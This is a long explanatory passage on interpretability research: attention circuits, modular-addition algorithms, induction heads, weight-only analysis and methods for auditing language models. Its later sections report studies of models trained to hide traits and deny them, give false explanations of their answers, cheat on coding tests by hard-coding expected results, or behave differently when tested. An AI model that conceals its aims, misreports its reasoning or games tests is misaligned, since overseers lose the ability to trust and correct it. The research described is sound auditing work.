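A weight between two ordinary neurons has the same strength for every input. An attention head's weights are fixed too, but how much information it takes from each earlier token depends on the text, and so does the route that information follows through the network. Enigma's current also changed its route, but the rotors advanced in the same way whatever letters the operator typed.

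In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model correctly continues with "Mary", and they identified 26 heads that together explained most of this behaviour. Some heads detect that John occurs twice, and others pass this information on so that later heads ignore him. The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it. If Mary gives the drink instead, the same name movers attend to John. The weights contain no fixed connection between the end of the sentence and Mary, because the model forms that connection while processing the text.

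An attention head that moves names in one kind of sentence may do something else in a computer program, so an investigator who has read all the weights must still specify which inputs she wants to explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, includes this requirement in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which always concerns a particular behaviour and a particular distribution of examples.

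### Parts that compensate for one another

Kevin Wang and colleagues then disabled the name movers, expecting the model to fail. The gap between the right and wrong names' scores fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before began to copy the right name.

This makes removal experiments hard to interpret. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the right name's score, and a backup head adds nothing while the first one works but adds 2.8 points when it doesn't. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.2, which makes it look unimportant. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. Only removing both reveals that the model depends on them. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs to try, plus larger groups.

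Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might encourage backups, but it can't be the whole explanation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between the attention layers of a language model trained without dropout. An Enigma had no such backups, so a broken wire left some lamps dark.

### The clock and the pizza

Even a simple task can have more than one solution. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer added numbers on a 113-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second solution, found in similar networks trained to add on a 59-hour clock.

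Both solutions place the numbers around circles. On a 12-hour dial, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. The "clock" solution adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network stores sines and cosines instead of angles, so it has to use the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This requires multiplying numbers from the two inputs. Attention can do this because it multiplies each token's value by a weight that depends on other tokens.

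The "pizza" solution takes the point halfway between the two positions, which needs no multiplication. The following sums all equal 2 on the dial:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 o'clock | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 7 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 7 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 3 + 11 | 1 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | none | 0 |

Every midpoint lies on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock. Each of the other answers has its own line through the centre, and together the lines cut the dial like a pizza. The network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

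The last row shows the weakness of this method. If the two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network gets around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Its score for the right answer still tends to be lower when the numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, while in the clock solution the score doesn't depend on the distance between them. An investigator may therefore be able to tell the two solutions apart from the scores, but not from the final answers alone.

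Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, equal attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Small changes to the training settings could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks contained both.

Later researchers disputed that these are different algorithms. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found that networks with either kind of attention represent the numbers in equivalent ways. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the solutions share an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 26 is the only number below 60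 that leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 1 when divided by 3, 4 and 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and only the right answer is in every set.

The two sides can agree about every weight and still disagree about how many algorithms there are, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Which level is better depends on what the explanation is for. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that an explanation should be short and show which small changes to a circuit would produce a desired new behavior. By that standard, the clock and the pizza are worth distinguishing, because altering the network's answers would require changing different steps in each.

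### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation of a network can meet the usual criteria for a good one. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

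One common strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then interpret each neuron in it as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. In a test on one tiny XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and each had on average about 536 valid interpretations.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network whose activity matches its intermediate steps. To test a match, the investigator runs the network on one input, replaces the activity of those parts with their activity on another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. In the same network, 159 matches passed this test perfectly, and they were not all to the same algorithm.

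A hand-built XOR network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Its first hidden neuron computes OR and its second computes AND:

| Inputs | OR neuron | AND neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | off | off | off |
| One on | on | off | on |
| Both on | on | on | off |

The output neuron could be computing "OR but not AND" or the XOR of the two hidden neurons. These interpretations differ only when the OR neuron is off and the AND neuron is on, which no input can cause. An investigator with white-box access could force the neurons into that state and observe the output, but the result would have no bearing on the network's normal behavior.

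Here the investigator has the original weights and can run any experiment on them, but several explanations still pass every test. This ambiguity differs from the scaling and ordering symmetries, which leave the weights themselves in doubt. To rule out some of the explanations, she needs stricter criteria for what counts as one. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether there needs to be a single explanation. Several may serve equally well if the aim is to predict and control a network.

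Their networks were tiny, and exhaustive search finds many explanations that no researcher would propose. A large model might have fewer reasonable explanations for a particular behaviour, but nobody can list them all to check.

### Circuits in a working language model

Researchers have nevertheless identified steps inside large models and shown that the models use them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute for its neurons, made up of 30 million features, most of them inactive at a time, and traced how the active features influenced each other and the answer.

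When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then promoted the answer "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than finding a transistor whose removal stops a game, because the hypothesis correctly predicted a specific new answer.

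They also traced how the model computed 36 + 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined that its last digit was 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. An investigator who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this method from ordinary addition with carrying.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head moved information from one token to another but not why the head attended to the source token. The substitute doesn't match the original model exactly, so findings from it need to be checked on the original, as in the Texas experiment.

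It is harder to tell from a model's internal activity whether its method is sound in general. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask competitors to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still succeed when the problem changes slightly. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the internal activity was right up to 58 per cent of the time, and one that used signals of the model's confidence was right up to 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. These simple baselines don't trace circuits, so better methods may do well, but the results show that access to the internals doesn't make the answer obvious.

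### Training networks to have simple circuits

If ordinary training doesn't produce parts with one job each, a different kind of training might. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons.

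One of their tasks was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
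3. The model predicts the matching mark.

They tested the circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values, and the model still did the task. When they deleted the circuit instead, the model failed, so the rest of the model could not do the task without it. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

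These models come closer to Enigma than any others described here, since a person can name the job of each part in a circuit. But they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They also show only that a network can have simple circuits after special training, not whether ordinary models contain similar ones.

### Reading attention heads from weights alone

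In November 2026, two groups showed that language models can find some working parts of a network without running it. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance.

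Kundu trained three transformers to predict the next character of Python code, of English, or of Japanese written in Latin letters. Each had 24 attention heads and about 7 million weights in its middle layers. He removed the parts that link each model's internal numbers to characters, so Claude had no direct way to tell which character was which. Claude could do calculations on the remaining weights but wasn't allowed to run any layer on any input.

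One task was to find the copying heads. If a text contains "ab" and later another "a", a copying head finds the earlier "a" and predicts that "b" will follow again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token information about the one before it. This connection can be detected in the weights, because multiplying the earlier head's output matrix by the matrix the later head uses to decide where to attend gives larger values than random matrices would. In all 15 runs, Claude looked for this kind of connection without being told to.

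Kundu then measured the heads' behaviour by running the full models on repeated random characters. By his threshold, each model had one copying head, and Claude had included it in all 15 runs. In every run, every head Claude named scored higher on copying than every head it left out. Claude sometimes named too many heads, usually listing four for the Python model instead of one. It also missed that model's strongest previous-token head every time, because it assumed such heads occur only in the first layer.

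This is the clearest evidence that weights alone can reveal what a part does, even in a network that nobody designed. It also fits the replies to the microprocessor study. Researchers had described copying heads years before, so Claude knew what to look for, as an engineer knows what an adder looks like. Claude did much worse at identifying the language each model had learned. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right only for the English model, even though its own calculations suggested that the Python model used a much larger character set. Astra had named the language correctly in all six of its attempts on similar networks.

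Kundu also asked Claude to repair a network that controlled a car in a simulated valley. The car has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out, but the network always pushed it to the right. Claude correctly diagnosed this from the weights, the program code for the task and a recording of one attempt. Its five repairs raised the success rate from zero to between 99.9 and 100 per cent. However, each repair inserted a well-known rule, to push in the direction the car is already moving, instead of fixing what the network had learned. Four of the five also disconnected the trained neurons. Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's proposal that someone understands a system when they can fix it, but a repair like this requires little knowledge of the original mechanism.

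In another test, Claude received the weights of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. Kundu had trained one to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified the trained version in all six runs, which covered three pairs of models, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. Kundu had given Claude the model's vocabulary, which may have made the task easier.

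Claude also had to say which attention head caused the difference. None of the heads it named from the weights passed Kundu's test, which required the head to attend much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model than in the other one. The test may have been unfair, because Claude's claims were about what the heads copy, and Kundu didn't check that by disabling them. When he let Claude enter its own texts and see where the heads attended, it named different heads, which passed in all six runs.

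## 2021–2026: Inferring mechanisms in language models from behaviour

Claude named attention heads better once it could choose its own texts and see where the heads attended. Someone with only black-box access can also choose the texts but sees only the model's predictions. Those predictions reveal more about the mechanism when the texts rule out more of the other explanations.

### Repeating random tokens

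One simple test gives a model 50 random tokens, then the same 50 in the same order. The model can only guess the tokens in the first half, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it is right once in 50,000 times on average. Transformers with two or more layers usually predict the second half much better.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that random tokens remove the influence of normal word patterns. A model might complete "The cat sat on the" with "mat" because the phrase is common, whether or not it appeared earlier. With random tokens, only the earlier text contains the answer, so better prediction shows that the model copies from its context. (Kim and Kim also repeated tokens, but to calculate weights from exact numerical outputs.)

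The improvement doesn't show how the model selects what to copy. Take the sequence k r p m k r p, which should continue with m. The model could copy the token four places before the one it has to predict, or find the earlier p and copy what came after it. A second probe, k r p m z k r p, can distinguish these rules because the first predicts z and the second still predicts m. But neither probe can show which heads carry out the rule, or whether attention is involved.

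### The induction head

In 2021 researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism that follows the second rule. It uses copying heads, which they called induction heads, of the same kind that Claude found in Kundu's networks. In the sequence k r p m k r p, a previous-token head has already marked m as following p, so at the last p the induction head can find m and raise m's score.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this takes two layers because m and the last p have no information in common at first. A head in the first layer can compare the two tokens, but m does not yet contain any information about what came before it. If models copy this way, one-layer models should be unable to do it.

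Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers at different stages of training. They gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and measured whether each head attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and whether the head's output raised that token's score. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in every model with more than one layer.

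In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions of the 500th token in a text with those of the 50th. The geometric mean probability of the right token was less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th token before the change, and about 1.5 times as high afterwards. The models also made new mistakes of the kind that copying would cause. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter", which the models became worse at predicting.

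Olsson and colleagues also ran interventions, because the two changes could have happened together without one causing the other. They altered the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with a mixture of each earlier token and the one before it, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. They also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small attention-only models, almost all the benefit of earlier text came from the induction heads. They did not run removal experiments on their largest models, where the evidence that induction heads played the main part was mostly correlational.

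### What later work changed

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might account for most of what large models learn from their context. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a more specific ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and then a new case to solve.

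Removing induction heads made the models worse at this, but some of those heads also behaved like function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm. On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters. The two studies used the term "in-context learning" for different abilities. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

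Induction heads don't do all the copying either. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports removing heads one after another, starting with those that copied least. The model's copying ability declined almost steadily from the start, which suggests that nearly all the heads contribute. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that most of the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small promote the right next token in repeated random sequences.

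An architecture without attention can learn to copy as well. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small two-layer models on sequences such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the answer is 3. They then replaced the first C with another token, which removed the information needed to find the answer. Finally, they restored the original internal activity between the two layers, at one position at a time, to see where the model had stored the link between C and 3. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for their largest transformer and their largest Mamba model, which has no attention:

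| Condition | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Original sequence | 100% | 90.3% |
| First C replaced | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Activity restored at the 3 | 100% | 5.4% |
| Activity restored at the last C | 4.3% | 90.3% |

The transformer's first layer had attached C to the 3, as the induction mechanism requires, whereas Mamba's first layer had already brought the answer to the last C. Further experiments showed that Mamba makes the association in a component that mixes each token with the few before it. Both models usually answer correctly, so their answers alone would not have revealed this difference.

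### Changing one thing in a prompt

Arora and colleagues compared two sequences that differed in a single token. An investigator without internal access can also use such controlled pairs. For example, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two inputs a and b, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30.

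The calculation was identical in both prompts, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. But renaming changes the length of the names as well as their meaning. Testing more pairs helped to separate these two effects. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. The names seem to mislead Gemma when they suggest a range.

Each prompt needs many responses because a language model's output is usually partly random. If a model makes an error half the time whatever the wording, single responses to two prompts will differ in whether they contain it half the time by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore collect many answers to the original prompt and many to a version with one token replaced by a similar one. They check whether answers to different prompts are less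 alike than answers to the same prompt. An auditor could use this to test whether a model's legal advice depends on a client's name.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other, like an attention head and its backup. If a model refuses any request that contains either of two words, and a prompt contains both, deleting only one does not stop the refusal. Ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and changing one factor at a time tests only 11 of them.

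Some behaviours are also too unstable for this method. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after almost any small rewording of the prompt. Even a clear result only identifies a cause in the prompt and doesn't show which parts of the model respond to it.

### Models trained to keep secrets

Researchers test which methods work best by training models to have a hidden trait and then seeing whether an investigator can find it. They know the right answer because they chose the trait.

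In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The second followed hidden instructions written in a simple code called Base64. The third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing. A smaller language model then had to guess each model's secret.

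Black-box methods were the most successful. The investigators started the model's answer for it, for example with "My secret is:", or had it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. They did worse on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but improved when the prompt asked for the word in another language. Some commercial interfaces do not let users write the start of the model's answer.

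The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's final layer to activity from a middle layer to show which tokens that activity makes likely. Both usually helped the guesser, but less than the best black-box methods did. One reason is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using the secret, so its activity may contain no trace of it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 14 traits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They gave each trait to Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the trait. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool.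 It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
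| The same three methods, prompts written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's activity to make it more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

The black-box methods helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the investigator often didn't do this, and in two-thirds of the runs where it could have continued plain text, it never tried. It also missed clues from the tools. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

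White-box tools helped most with models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. For models given the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

### When the model's explanation is false

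If a model will explain its own behaviour when asked, a white-box tool may reveal nothing new. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that each answered yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy based on ten facts, such as whether logging is on. Each rule used one to four facts. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a false reason based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

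The investigator, another language model, saw the answers to ten random cases and had to predict the rest. The table shows how often it was right when given various kinds of additional information. Most figures have a margin of error of about two points.

| Additional information | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
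| Relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients (white-box) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder (white-box) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (white-box) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the explanation was true, asking the model for it worked at least as well as any white-box method. When it was false or missing, relevance patching did best, scoring about four to five points higher than the ten answers alone. Gradients, a related method, estimate how much the answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so they resemble a large set of controlled pairs calculated from the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from these two methods depended on whether a fact was part of the rule, while scores from most other tools depended more on which fact it was.

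Every method failed on the most complicated rules, where each was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time. A rule with four facts sorts the cases into 16 groups, and ten random cases would cover fewer than eight of them on average. Relevance patching still helped identify which facts mattered, but the investigator also needed the exact thresholds and combinations.

A simple program that knew only that the rule was a decision tree, and saw only the ten answers, scored between 76.3 and 78.5 per cent. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as the best white-box method. The investigators also couldn't choose their ten cases. Someone who could might change one fact at a time, so the experiment doesn't show the limit of black-box questioning.

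### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

Researchers had implanted all the traits in these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models' responses to real user prompts, such as Gemma's error with randomNum. For each behaviour, an automated investigator changed the prompts in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

They used the results to test whether white-box tools help explain behaviour. A language model read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools still didn't help when they repeated the test with three different predictors, or when they had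 another model spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool describes activity in plain English, and its descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. The predictor was not allowed to alter the model's activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so the result doesn't apply to interventions such as those of Arora and colleagues.

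### Prediction or mechanism

Researchers disagree about whether an investigator needs to know a model's mechanism. One view is that the aim should be to predict behaviour, because people who use a model need to know what it will do, and that an account of the model's parts has little practical use unless it improves predictions. The success of black-box methods in the auditing tests supports this view, as does another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. They trained models on the results of changed prompts, and the models became better at predicting how further changes would affect their own behaviour, including for prompts from a different source. A second model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the improvement didn't seem to depend on the first model having special access to its own internal state.

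The opposing view is that a finite number of tests always leaves some conditions untested. Moore's counter, for example, changes a machine's behaviour at press 1,001. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures can't reliably detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under testing but has other aims. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a hidden behaviour, 1,000 random prompts will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

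*AuditBench* includes a trait of this kind, in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An investigator who could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and the white-box tools didn't help. Several of them read the model's activity on 50 general prompts, which may never have activated the trait. Reading activity also covers only a finite number of inputs, although it yields more information about each one. Having the model write the user's messages did work. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. For models with the weaker secrecy training, this succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

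Induction heads are better evidence that mechanisms are worth studying. Olsson and colleagues knew that the process needs information about the previous token, so they could predict that one-layer models would lack the ability and that a small change to the architecture would provide it. Tests with repeated random tokens alone would not have suggested either prediction. Knowing a mechanism can therefore help predict the effects of changing the model, not only the prompt. However, several explanations of a network can pass the same tests, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is the only possible one.

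Implanted traits also may not resemble those that arise naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted three harmless traits, including a preference for Italian food, each in several different ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the traits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The oracles were right 41.1 per cent of the time for models trained directly on the trait, but only 16.3 per cent for models that had learned it from another model's answers. When Szablewski and colleagues added the trait to part of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural trait might arise, the figure was 10.8 per cent. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures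 may not hold for larger ones.

Narrow training can leave obvious traces. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained a model on the secret word without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box methods worked unrealistically well. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted secret stands out because it appears in the model's activity without appearing in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt, so finding it in the activity isn't surprising. Black-box results may also depend on the training. Having models continue plain text revealed over 80 per cent of the *AuditBench* traits in those trained on documents, but worked much less well on those trained on conversations.

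White-box tools are most needed when no change of prompt can settle the question. Anthropic, for instance, has used them to investigate whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. Rewriting the prompt to look less like a test might change the model's behaviour for other reasons. Nobody can check the tool's answer directly in such a case, so confidence in it has to come from testing the tool on questions whose answers are known. On the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the three tools did no better than reading the conversation.
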